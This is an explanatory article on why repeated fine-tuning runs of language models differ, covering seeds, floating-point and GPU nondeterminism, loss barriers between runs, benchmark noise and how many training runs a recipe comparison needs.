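# Run-to-run variance and recipe sensitivity in language model fine-tuning

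## What a post-training recipe fixes and what it leaves to chance

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned to predict text. Companies and research groups use it to turn the model into an assistant that answers questions, works through mathematics problems or declines dangerous requests. A team that fine-tunes the same model twice, with the same data and settings, will usually get two models that behave slightly differently, and sometimes the difference is larger.

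In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) ran the same training on a 70-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the random seed. The average test scores were 71.8, 70.0 and 72.6. If they had done only the second run, they could not have told whether its score reflected their data and methods or an unlucky seed.

A developer tests the model from one run and then trusts the method that produced it. If that model's honesty or caution came partly from chance, the next run of the same method may produce a model that lacks it.

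### From raw text to a finished model

The first stage of training, pretraining, starts with a network whose weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its output) are random and trains it on several trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) drew the starting weights for OLMo 2, a family of Ai2 models, from a truncated bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.02. They then trained the models on 4 to 6.6 trillion tokens, depending on model size.

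Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from the largest base model in Meta's Llama 3.1 family. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties. The output contains the correct name, but a user would hardly call it an answer.

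Post-training covers everything that follows, and in the Ai2 models it has three main stages.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model on a file of prompts with example responses. Each update changes the weights to make the example responses more probable. The Tülu 3 file has 939,344 prompts, and training goes through it twice in batches of 128, for a total of about 14,700 updates. The resulting model responds to questions in the form of an answer.

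Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the SFT model on pairs of responses, with one response in each pair marked as better. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the SFT model. To build the pairs, Lambert and colleagues collected four responses to each prompt and had GPT-4o rate them from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. They used the response with the highest mean rating as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the lower-rated responses.

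Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) starts from the DPO model and uses prompts whose answers a program can check, about 30,000 in Tülu 3. The model writes its own answers rather than learning from example responses, the program marks them, and the algorithm makes the rewarded answers more probable. In Tülu 3, a correct answer receives a reward of 10 and a wrong one receives 0, less a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point.

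*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) uses a different scheme to train the later Olmo 3 family. It samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose three of eight answers are correct, with a reward of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The average is 0.375, so each correct answer counts as +0.625 and each wrong one as −0.375. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every answer counts as zero, so the group provides no training signal and the training code drops it.

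A *recipe* is the full specification of a training process: base model, data, order of stages, algorithm, settings and code. *Hyperparameters* are the settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) and the number of passes through the data. Recipes include details as small as whether the template that marks off the speakers in a conversation ends with a line break.

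A *run* is one execution of a recipe and produces one model. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved during training. The finished model need not be the last checkpoint. For the RLVR stage of Tülu 3, for example, Lambert and colleagues released a checkpoint from before the end of the run at every model size. *LoRA* is a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources by keeping the original weights fixed and training small matrices added to them.

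A *benchmark* is a set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. An *ablation* is an experiment that changes one part of a recipe to measure its effect. For example, Lambert and colleagues removed the WildChat data (real conversations between users and chatbots) from the SFT file and retrained their 8-billion-parameter model. Its average benchmark score fell from 60.1 to 58.9. Because an ablation compares particular runs of two recipes, the difference it measures can also reflect run-to-run variation.

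### Three kinds of variation

When two scores differ, there are three possible reasons, and discussions of fine-tuning often run them together.

*Evaluation noise* is variation in the measured score of a model whose weights stay the same. It arises because the model may sample its answers at random, the benchmark has a limited number of questions, and the serving software can introduce small differences.

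*Run-to-run variance* is the spread of results among runs of one recipe that differ only in their seed or in unpredictable hardware behaviour. The runs produce different models, and the differences would remain even if the models could be measured perfectly.

*Recipe sensitivity* is how much the result changes when the recipe changes. It depends on which setting is changed. For example, a new learning rate can make the results worse even when a new batch size has little effect.

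An invented example shows all three. A team has recipe A and recipe B, which differ only in learning rate. It runs each recipe with three seeds and gives each of the six models the same test three times.

| Recipe and seed | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Model's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, seed 1 | 61.7 | 62.0 | 62.3 | 62.0 |
| A, seed 2 | 60.3 | 59.8 | 59.9 | 60.0 |
| A, seed 3 | 61.2 | 60.7 | 61.1 | 61.0 |
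| B, seed 1 | 63.4 | 62.9 | 63.0 | 63.1 |
| B, seed 2 | 62.1 | 62.6 | 62.5 | 62.4 |
| B, seed 3 | 60.5 | 60.2 | 60.8 | 60.5 |

Scores within each row vary by about half a point because of evaluation noise. This shows only part of the noise, since all three tests use the same questions. Run-to-run variance is visible in the last column among models trained with the same recipe, whose scores span 2.0 points for A and 2.6 for B. Recipe sensitivity is the difference between the recipes' averages, 61.0 for A and 62.0 for B, so the change in learning rate seems to make a difference of one point.

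Suppose the team had trained only one model with each recipe, using seed 1 for A and seed 3 for B. It would see 62.0 against 60.5 and choose A. Repeating the tests on these two models would only make the team more confident in a misleading comparison. Even with all six models, the evidence for B is weak. The one-point difference has a standard error of about one point, so a gap of this size could easily arise between two equally good recipes.

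Lambert points out a practical difference between evaluation noise and run-to-run variance. A team can reduce evaluation noise by testing the same checkpoint repeatedly, and a high score that came from this noise disappears at the next test. More testing doesn't reduce run-to-run variance, but the team can benefit from that variance because it can keep and release the weights from a lucky run.

### What a seed controls

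Computers calculate "random" numbers from a starting number called the seed. With the same seed, the same software produces the same sequence. The seed's value has no meaning of its own. In Lambert and colleagues' SFT runs, for example, seed 123 gave the best of five models at 8 billion parameters and the worst of three at 70 billion.

What the sequence decides depends on the stage.

| Stage | Random choices that follow from the seed |
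|---|---|
| Pretraining | All the starting weights; the order of the text |
| SFT | The order of the examples; the starting values of any new weights, such as LoRA matrices; dropout, if the recipe uses it |
| DPO | The order of the pairs; any new weights; dropout, if the recipe uses it |
| RLVR | The order of the prompts; the answers that the model samples |

Dropout turns off random parts of the network during training to keep the model from relying too heavily on any one of them. Lambert and colleagues disabled it for reinforcement learning. The algorithm compares the probability of an answer at two different times, and dropout would distort that comparison by randomly changing which parts of the network are active.

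Ordinary SFT adds no new weights, so without dropout the seed determines little besides the order of the examples. Even so, the 70-billion-parameter runs above ended 2.6 points apart. Chance has more influence in reinforcement learning because the model trains on its own sampled answers. In the Olmo 3 scheme, a prompt contributes to the update if it yields one correct answer in eight, but is excluded if a slightly less lucky draw yields none.

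Runs with the same seed can still differ, however. Most open fine-tuning code uses the software library PyTorch, whose documentation page *Reproducibility* (2026) does not guarantee identical results across versions or platforms, even with identical seeds. One reason is that computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digits of the total, and graphics processors (GPUs) often add partial results in whatever order they arrive. Several fast routines for attention, the operation by which a language model relates each token to earlier ones, are nondeterministic by default in the backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights.

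Developers can switch on deterministic versions of many operations, though these are usually slower. They may also have to seed several random number generators, because Python and the numerical library NumPy each have their own, and the processes that load the data need separate seeding.

Timing is another source of chance in large reinforcement learning runs. To keep their hardware busy, Lambert and colleagues had some GPUs generate answers while others updated the weights. If generation runs ahead of training, the model learns from answers generated by an older version of itself. How old that version is can depend on the speed of the machines, which no seed controls. They addressed this by always training on the second-latest batch of answers.

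The recipe also fixes some choices that were originally random. When Lambert and colleagues built the DPO file, they picked at random which models would respond to each prompt and which of the weaker responses would serve as the rejected one. Everyone who trains on the published file uses the same draws, so their runs don't show the variation that different draws might have caused. Some of the responses also came from an SFT model that the team had already trained, so a new SFT run would strictly need new preference data. A study that varies the seed at one stage and keeps the other files fixed will therefore probably understate how much two complete repetitions could differ.

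### What Ai2 releases

Outsiders can study all this only with the recipe, which developers rarely share. Lambert and colleagues noted that as of 20 November 2024, developers had not released the post-training data for any of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. Many developers publish final weights. A researcher with only those can measure evaluation noise but cannot repeat the training run.

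The Tülu 3 release contains the SFT, preference and RLVR data, the training code, the test suite and the hyperparameters. It also includes separate checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RLVR at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, so a researcher can start from any stage. Its base models are Meta's Llama 3.1, whose pretraining data is not public. For OLMo 2, Ai2 trained its own base models, and Walsh and colleagues released the pretraining data, the training logs and thousands of intermediate checkpoints along with the weights. They based the post-training on Tülu 3 but adjusted the hyperparameters and used somewhat different data, so it is technically a new recipe.

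Ai2 adopted the term "model flow" for Olmo 3, and its release announcement, *Olmo 3*, defines it as the full life cycle of a model, including every stage, checkpoint, dataset and dependency. Ettinger and colleagues accordingly published data, code and logs for both pretraining and post-training. They also describe how they swept over learning rates and ran stages several times, reasoning that the theory of post-training is less developed and the right settings have to be found by experiment.

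Repeating a run is affordable, at least for the smaller models. Lambert and colleagues report that the final 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model took 192 GPU-hours of SFT, 80 of DPO and 520 of RLVR. That comes to roughly $1,600 at the $2 per GPU-hour that Ettinger and colleagues use in their accounts, before evaluation and failed jobs. The 70-billion-parameter version comes to about $14,600.

Lambert estimates that developing a recipe easily takes 10 to 100 times as much compute as the final few runs, and says the Tülu 3 team went through thousands of experiments and evaluations on small models. An outsider who reuses the recipe can skip that expense and spend the money on running it with more seeds. The Tülu 3 release lists only one checkpoint for each stage and model size, so it doesn't show how much results vary between seeds.

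## How tiny differences grow into different models

Two runs with the same recipe and seed start from identical weights and process the same examples in the same order, but they can still end up with different weights if a single addition rounds differently in one of them.

### Where the first difference comes from

Computers store a neural network's numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. Language models commonly use the 16-bit format BF16. Between 1 and 2, it can represent only multiples of 1/128, or about 0.0078.

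This makes the order of a sum matter. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043. That is slightly closer to 1.0078 than to 1, so the computer stores 1.0078. If it starts with 1 + 0.0016, the result rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which rounds to 1 again. The 32-bit format FP32 has much finer spacing and gives the same answer in both orders here, but its answer for the sum of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 still depends on the order.

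Longer sums have more possible results. For Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He shuffled eight numbers 10,000 times and added them in each order. The exact total is zero, but the computer produced 102 different totals.

A GPU can change the order of addition by adding its cores' partial results as they arrive, but Thinking Machines Lab points out that this is rarer than many people assume. The kernels (GPU programs) that calculate a language model's output usually combine these results in a fixed order and give the same output every time.

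The main exception is the backward pass of attention, which only training needs. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to how the work is divided. Each core handles one block of the text and calculates how that block contributes to the gradients of many other tokens. (A gradient gives the direction and size of the change each weight needs.) Many cores therefore add to the same totals, in whatever order they finish.

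Changing the batch shape can alter the order of addition even when no cores are racing each other. If a kernel receives many rows of numbers, it can give each core complete sums to work on. If it receives only a few, it may split each sum among several cores so that none sit idle. Horace He multiplied the first row of a 2,048-row matrix by another matrix, first alone and then together with the other rows, and got different numbers for the same row, even though each calculation gives identical results when repeated. A team that moves a training run from eight GPUs to four can therefore change the gradients without changing the seed or the examples.

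When a model generates text, a rounding difference can change a whole answer. Yuan and colleagues had models always choose the most probable next token and varied only the GPU type, the number of GPUs and the batch size. In one case, the probabilities of "know" and "have" were 49.75% and 43.91% in one answer and 46.64% and 46.65% in the other, so the first answer continued with "know" and the second with "have". Reinforcement learning uses generated answers as training data, and a mismatch between the sampling and training software can cause further problems.

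### How the difference grows

The first rounding difference leaves the two runs with slightly different weights. Each run then computes its next gradient at its own weights, so the gradients also differ, and the next update can push the runs further apart.

For a single weight, the arithmetic is simple. Let d be the gap between the runs, η the learning rate and h the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the weight changes. After one step of plain gradient descent, the gap is approximately

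(1 − ηh) × d

In a gentle valley, h is positive and the gap shrinks because both runs slide toward the same bottom. On a ridge, h is negative and they slide apart. With η = 0.1 and h = −1, the gap grows by 10% per step, and 200 steps multiply it by about 190 million. The gap also grows in a very steep valley, where each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last. This is a simplification because a real network has millions or billions of weights and its curvature keeps changing.

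Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured how a tiny difference grows in a real network. They trained an image classifier twice on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, with every source of randomness switched off. In the second run they changed one starting weight by the smallest amount that FP32 can register, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The two runs' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 points after two, and 10.42 points after three.

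By the end of training, the accuracies were close again, at 90.0% and 90.12%. But models with similar accuracy can still give different answers. In a larger experiment with 100 runs per condition, pairs of models disagreed on 10.5% to 10.7% of the test images, with almost no difference between runs that varied the starting weights, the data order or only the nondeterministic GPU routines. Summers and Dinneen argue that any change to the weights, however small, sets off the same growth, so the size of the original disturbance hardly matters.

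Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, repeated the test by multiplying one weight by 1.001. After 128 passes through the data, the altered and unaltered models disagreed on 5.14% of predictions, compared with 5.19% for models with different seeds. In short runs, the small change caused less disagreement (7.0% to 7.5%) than a new seed did (about 8.5%). The short-run result matters for fine-tuning, which often makes only a few passes through its data.

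### Measuring whether two runs reached the same solution

A direct comparison of weights is hard to interpret, because two sets of weights can be far apart and still work equally well. A more useful test is to mix the two models in varying proportions and see whether the mixtures work. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two models and L is the loss (the error that training tries to reduce), the *loss barrier* is

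B = max over α of [ L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − αL(θ₁) − (1 − α)L(θ₂) ], for α between 0 and 1

The first term is the loss of a mixture, and the other two give the loss it would have if loss changed linearly between the endpoints. Suppose the models have losses of 0.10 and 0.12, and the half-and-half mixture has the highest loss of any mixture, 0.90. The barrier is 0.90 − 0.11 = 0.79. Two models are *linearly connected* if the barrier is close to zero. They then lie in the same low-loss region, often called a basin, which makes it possible to average their weights.

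Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used a version of this test based on classification error. They trained an image network partway, copied it, and finished training the copies with different data orders. When they made the copies at the very start, the mixtures did no better than random guessing for all but the smallest network. When they copied a small CIFAR-10 network after 3% of training, the final models were linearly connected. For a larger network trained on ImageNet, a much bigger image collection, this took 20% of training.

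Different data orders keep disturbing the copies throughout training, so this experiment can't show how small a disturbance is enough to make them diverge. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) therefore disturbed each run only once. They trained a network up to a chosen moment, copied it and added a small amount of noise to one copy's weights. They then trained both copies deterministically on the same examples in the same order. Without the noise, the copies ended up identical. The researchers compared the final models by loss barrier, distance between the weights and similarity of internal activity.

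Adding noise at 0.01% of the scale of the initial weights to a small CIFAR-10 network at the start of training produced a large barrier. Changing a single weight was enough, even though that change was well below ordinary hardware noise. The same noise had much less effect after only 0.5% of training. By the halfway point, noise had to reach about 10% of the initial weight scale to produce any barrier. Reordering the neurons of one model to match the other did not lower the barriers, which suggests that the models had learned different functions rather than the same function with the neurons in a different order.

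Kwok and colleagues also found that neither the distance nor the barrier grew exponentially during training. The one-weight formula shows why runs can separate, but it doesn't predict how fast they do.

Summers and Dinneen's results seem to conflict with this early stabilisation. They introduced randomness only after 50 of 500 passes and still found nearly as much variation in final accuracy. The results probably differ because the two groups measured different things. Models in the same basin can give different answers to individual questions, so a zero barrier doesn't guarantee identical behaviour.

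### Starting from a pretrained model

Fine-tuning runs start from shared weights that are well past the chaotic early stage of training, when tiny disturbances matter most. The network already has useful features, and fine-tuning mostly adjusts them, so two runs have fewer ways to settle on different solutions. Runs from scratch have to develop those features during that early stage.

The vision experiments in *The Butterfly Effect* fit this account. Kwok and colleagues pretrained a network on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. When they fine-tuned from a late checkpoint, adding noise between 0.001% and 1% of the initial weight scale left the barrier at 0.00 to two decimal places. The runs stayed in the same basin, but their final weights were still about 38 to 40 units apart, almost regardless of the size of the noise.

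In language models, more pretraining sometimes led to higher barriers. The group fine-tuned BERT, an early language model used mainly for classification, from checkpoints after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of the five tasks, the most heavily pretrained checkpoint gave the largest barriers. On school mathematics problems, later checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an earlier Ai2 model with about a billion parameters, also led to higher barriers than the first one. The first checkpoint had seen 4 billion tokens, and the later ones had seen up to 3 trillion.

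An Alignment Forum post, *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, had predicted the opposite, arguing that longer pretraining places a model deeper in a basin, so that fine-tuning runs stay together. Part of its evidence was that fine-tuned copies of BERT often end up disconnected, while copies of RoBERTa, a similar model with much longer pretraining, do not. Kwok and colleagues tested the effect of pretraining length better by comparing checkpoints of the same model instead of two separate models, although they averaged only two runs per setting. They suspect that a heavily trained model may overfit its pretraining data and become brittle. Starting from pretrained weights usually makes runs more alike, but additional pretraining doesn't always increase the similarity.

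### Why equally good models disagree

Jordan's paper, which first circulated as *Calibrated Chaos*, gives a mathematical reason to expect runs to disagree. Its main assumption is *class-wise calibration*. Suppose we train a classifier many times and collect all the pictures that 30% of the runs label "cat". If the runs are calibrated as a group, 30% of those pictures are cats, and the same holds for every other percentage and class.

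Consider a yes-or-no question that a fraction q of runs answer with "yes". Under calibration, "yes" is correct for a fraction q of such questions. A randomly chosen run is then wrong with probability

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

On each of these questions, the variance between runs (scoring an error as 1 and a correct answer as 0) is q(1 − q), which is half the error rate. If all runs agreed on every answer, q would always be 0 or 1 and the error rate would be zero, so the runs in a calibrated group that makes mistakes must disagree on some answers.

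For a test of n questions drawn independently from one source, Jordan proves that

expected variance of the test error = E/(2n) + (1 − 1/n) × V

Here E is the average error rate and V is the variance in the runs' true error rates, measured over an unlimited supply of questions from the same source. With an error rate of 10% and 1,000 questions, the first term alone gives a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, so scores would vary that much even if every run were equally good. With k classes instead of two, Jordan proves only a lower bound, E/(nk).

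The evidence from small image classifiers is strong. Without V, the formula closely predicted the variation in 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10. Jordan also trained a ten-class network 60,000 times. Its test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 points across runs, but the estimated standard deviation of its true accuracy was only 0.03 points. Runs in the top quarter on one half of the test set beat the average by 0.02 points on the other half.

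But V isn't always small. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one, so some of the larger model's runs really were better than others.

Accuracy varies more between runs when the test data differs from the training data. Across 1,000 ImageNet runs, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary test photographs but 0.257 on sketches. A chatbot's users will also send it prompts unlike its training examples, and seeds may matter most on those prompts.

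The theorem doesn't cover generated text either. It assumes a fixed list of classes with one correct class per question, while a chatbot can write many acceptable answers. Treating every possible answer as its own class would make k so large that the lower bound falls almost to zero. A calibrated classifier's disagreements are therefore a poor guide to how much two chatbots will differ in tone or caution.

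### Repeating a run exactly

To repeat a run bit for bit, a team has to fix the seeds and software versions, use deterministic kernels, keep the same type and number of GPUs, and divide each batch among them in the same way. Qiang and colleagues write that companies increasingly treat deterministic training as standard practice because it helps engineers track down failures such as a sudden jump in the loss.

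FlashAttention-3, a widely used set of attention kernels, has a deterministic mode that makes cores add their results in a fixed order, which reduces backward-pass throughput by up to 37.9%. Qiang and colleagues made this deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast by rearranging the work so that cores wait less. *FoldAttention* (Achanta, 2026) removes the need for a fixed order by rounding each partial result to an integer on a common scale before adding. Integer addition is exact if the total fits in the available bits, so adding in any order gives the same result. Achanta's deterministic backward pass was 1.05 times as fast as the fastest nondeterministic one.

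Reproducing a reinforcement learning run also requires the model to sample the same answers each time. Thinking Machines Lab wrote kernels whose results don't depend on batch size but can still differ between GPU designs. ReproFuse, the system in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), removes those remaining differences by restricting all arithmetic to one standardised operation.

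A training run can be exactly repeatable without being stable. Kwok and colleagues could repeat their runs perfectly, yet changing one weight led to a different model. Fixing the seed selects one of the many results the recipe could produce, and repeating the run only returns that same result. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, Thomas trained a small language model twice with seed 42 and got identical weights, with a test loss of 3.692, but seeds 22 and 67 gave lower losses of 3.673 and 3.654.

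For the same reason, using the same seed for both runs in an ablation doesn't make the comparison fair. The change being tested also disturbs the weights, and in an unstable run that disturbance alone can produce a different model, even if the change has no real benefit.

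## Separating training variance from evaluation noise

If a team writes a test score as the sum of a recipe's average, a run effect and an evaluation error, it can see how much it gains from extra runs and how much from extra tests.

### The parts of a score

Suppose a team trains n models with one recipe, changing only the seed, and gives each model the same test K times. Model r's score on attempt k is

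y_rk = μ + a_r + e_rk

The *recipe mean* μ is the average score over all the models the recipe could produce. The *run effect* a_r is how far model r's true score lies from that mean, and the *evaluation error* e_rk is whatever the test adds on one occasion. If the run effects and errors are independent, their variances add:

variance of one score = σ²_run + σ²_eval

variance of the team's average = σ²_run/n + σ²_eval/(nK)

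Training more models (increasing n) reduces both terms, while testing each model more times (increasing K) reduces only the evaluation term. In an invented example, the standard deviation is 1 point between runs and 1.5 points between tests of the same model.

| Models trained | Tests per model | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
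| 10 | 1 | 0.57 |

The choice of questions adds an error that neither n nor K reduces. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides evaluation error into *prediction noise*, which comes from the different answers a model samples to the same question, and *data noise*, which comes from the particular questions in the test. Suppose a model can answer half of all the questions a test writer might ask. On a random 100 of them, its score has a standard deviation of 5 points, even if it always gives the same answer to the same question. Repeating the test with the same 100 questions won't reveal this error, which only a longer test reduces.

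*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) examines the case where two recipes share a test set. Unusually easy questions may raise both recipes' scores equally, in which case the effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. But if the questions happen to suit one recipe, the effect remains in the difference, and extra runs neither reduce nor expose it.

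### How noisy common tests are

Ai2 measured prediction noise while developing Olmo 3. The team evaluated each of 14 models three times, calculated a standard deviation for each model and averaged the 14 results. Lambert gives the figures, in points:

| Benchmark | Subject | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 1.48 |
| AlpacaEval 3 | Chat quality | 1.24 |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 0.88 |
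| ZebraLogic | Logic puzzles | 0.56 |
| Omega | Mathematics | 0.56 |
| AIME 24 (average of 32) | Competition mathematics | 0.54 |
| HumanEvalPlus | Programming | 0.46 |
| AgiEval | Human exams | 0.43 |
| BigBenchHard | Mixed reasoning | 0.39 |
| LiveCodeBench (average of 10) | Programming | 0.29 |
| MBPPPlus | Programming | 0.27 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 0.25 |
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 0.22 |
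| PopQA | Factual recall | 0.16 |

The difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation √2 times as large as that of a single score, or about 2.1 points on GPQA. Two equally good models will often score 2 points apart on that test, but a 2-point gap on MMLU would be far outside the prediction noise.

LiveCodeBench is among the stable tests only because Ai2 averaged ten evaluations of each model. Averaging k independent evaluations divides the standard deviation by √k, so a standard deviation of 0.29 for an average of ten implies about 0.9 for a single evaluation, close to IFEval's. Repeating LiveCodeBench took little compute because it has few prompts. Averaging works for any benchmark, but the compute required grows in proportion to k, and halving the noise takes four times as many evaluations.

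The table probably understates prediction noise a little, because a standard deviation from three values is about 11% too low on average. It also leaves out data noise and training variance, since every figure comes from repeated tests of fixed weights on fixed questions. In the 2026 lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert suggests treating a gap of about one point between scores in two press releases as noise. That rule is for finished models, and a claim that one recipe is better than another needs a larger gap because it must also allow for training variance.

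Data noise can be larger than anything in the table. The GPQA-Diamond subset of GPQA has 198 questions, so a model that scores 77% has a standard error of about 3 points from the questions alone. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes tests of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss with different prompts and sampling settings. The model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences weren't statistically significant with so few questions.

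Small mathematics tests are noisier still. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) evaluated nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed for sampling answers. Scores varied by up to 15 points on the 30-question AIME 2024 and 13 points on the 40-question AMC 2023. Running the same model on five computing clusters moved its AIME score by up to 8 points, even after averaging over several seeds. The paper recommends at least ten evaluations for tests this small.

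They then retested models that other teams had made by applying reinforcement learning to a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Over ten evaluations, the starting model averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024. Open-RS2 averaged 31.3%, a gain smaller than its standard error of about 2.9 points. DeepScaleR averaged 37.0%, a gain of more than three standard errors. This is good evidence that the released DeepScaleR model beats its starting point on that test, but weaker evidence about the training recipe, because Hochlehnert and colleagues tested one released model and not several training runs.

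Measuring the run effect requires repeated training. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens each. The models saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. The group evaluated 21 checkpoints from each run on 13 benchmarks and compared the standard deviation between seeds with a 95% confidence interval for a single model's score. Dividing the half-width of that interval by 1.96 gives a standard error, which puts the two on the same scale:

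| Benchmark | Questions | Standard deviation between seeds | Standard error from the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 100 | 2.15 | 4.23 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.57 | 0.37 |

Madaan and colleagues conclude that seed variation is generally well below the confidence interval. On the common scale, however, it exceeds the standard error on five of the 13 benchmarks. Seed variation can be smaller than the standard error because all ten models answer the same questions, so data noise doesn't contribute to the differences between their scores. A confidence interval from one model therefore can't replace repeated runs. These figures come from lightly trained base models, which still scored around chance on MMLU, and may not carry over to fine-tuning.

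### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a team compares two recipes with n runs of each. Let σ be the standard deviation of one run's score, including evaluation error, and let Δ be the true difference between the recipes. The measured difference between the averages estimates Δ with a standard error of σ√(2/n).

A two-sided test at the 5% level counts a difference as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The measured difference will fall more than 1.28 standard errors below the true one 10% of the time. To pass the test with 90% probability (its *power*), the true difference must therefore be at least 1.96 + 1.28 standard errors:

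Δ ≥ (1.96 + 1.28) × σ√(2/n)

Solving for n gives

n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28)σ/Δ)²

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, apply this formula to a Greek fine-tuning project with σ = 4.4 points. For their largest effect, 6.3 points, n must be at least 2 × (3.24 × 4.4/6.3)² = 10.2, so they would need 11 runs of each recipe. For an effect about half as large, 3.2 points, the formula gives 39.7, so they would need 40 runs of each recipe, roughly four times as many.

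Repeated evaluation reduces the number of training runs needed, but only up to a limit. With the invented figures above (1 point between runs, 1.5 between tests), detecting a one-point difference takes 69 runs per recipe if the team tests each model once. Testing each model ten times reduces this to 26 runs, and more testing cannot bring it below 21.

Comparing two single runs can reliably detect only a very large effect. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, sets the threshold for a difference between two runs at 2.77σ (1.96 × √2 × σ), where σ is the standard deviation of a single run's score. At σ = 4.4 points, the two runs would have to differ by more than 12 points.

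Showing that two recipes perform equally well also takes many runs. A team that finds no significant difference may have trained too few models. Knopov and Shvai count two methods as equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within a margin chosen in advance. In an earlier experiment, two methods scored within 0.006 of each other on a classification measure that runs from 0 to 1. With two runs per method and a margin of 0.01, the chance of confirming equivalence was about 3%. An 80% chance would take 12 runs per method, even if the methods were truly identical.

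Pairing can reduce the cost. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so comparing them question by question removes much of the data noise. The variance of the difference between models A and B is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

and the covariance is positive when they succeed on the same questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this method for comparing two models. On the 164 programming problems of HumanEval, Wang estimates that two models near 50% must differ by about 11 points for significance without pairing and about 8 with it. Pairing combined with averaging over many sampled answers lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points. None of this removes the run effect.

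Pairing runs by seed is less dependable because it helps only if a seed that gives a good result with one recipe tends to do so with the other. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on 15 shared seeds and reports a correlation of −0.36 between the paired results, so pairing widened the confidence interval.

### What three to five runs can tell

Most teams can't afford 11 runs per recipe, let alone 40, and make do with three to five. If s is the standard deviation they observe, and the scores follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence intervals are as follows:

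| Runs | Interval for the recipe mean | Interval for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | average ± 2.48s | 0.52s to 6.28s |
| 5 | average ± 1.24s | 0.60s to 2.87s |
| 10 | average ± 0.72s | 0.69s to 1.83s |

For the three 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 runs, the sample standard deviation is 1.33 and the 95% confidence interval for the recipe mean runs from 68.2 to 74.8. Two more runs would roughly halve the interval's width if the standard deviation stayed the same.

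The uncertainty in the standard deviation is the bigger problem, since the sample-size formula depends on σ². Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated their 4.4 points from three runs, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7. Detecting the 6.3-point effect would take 3 runs per recipe at the low end of that interval and 406 at the high end, so the estimate of 11 runs above is very uncertain.

These intervals also assume that runs scatter evenly around a typical value, but some recipes usually work and occasionally fail. If nine runs score 76 and one scores 66, the average is 75 and the standard deviation is 3.2. Those figures suggest many runs around 72 and 78, though none of the ten came near either score. The Greek runs may follow this pattern, with two near 76 and one at 68.7.

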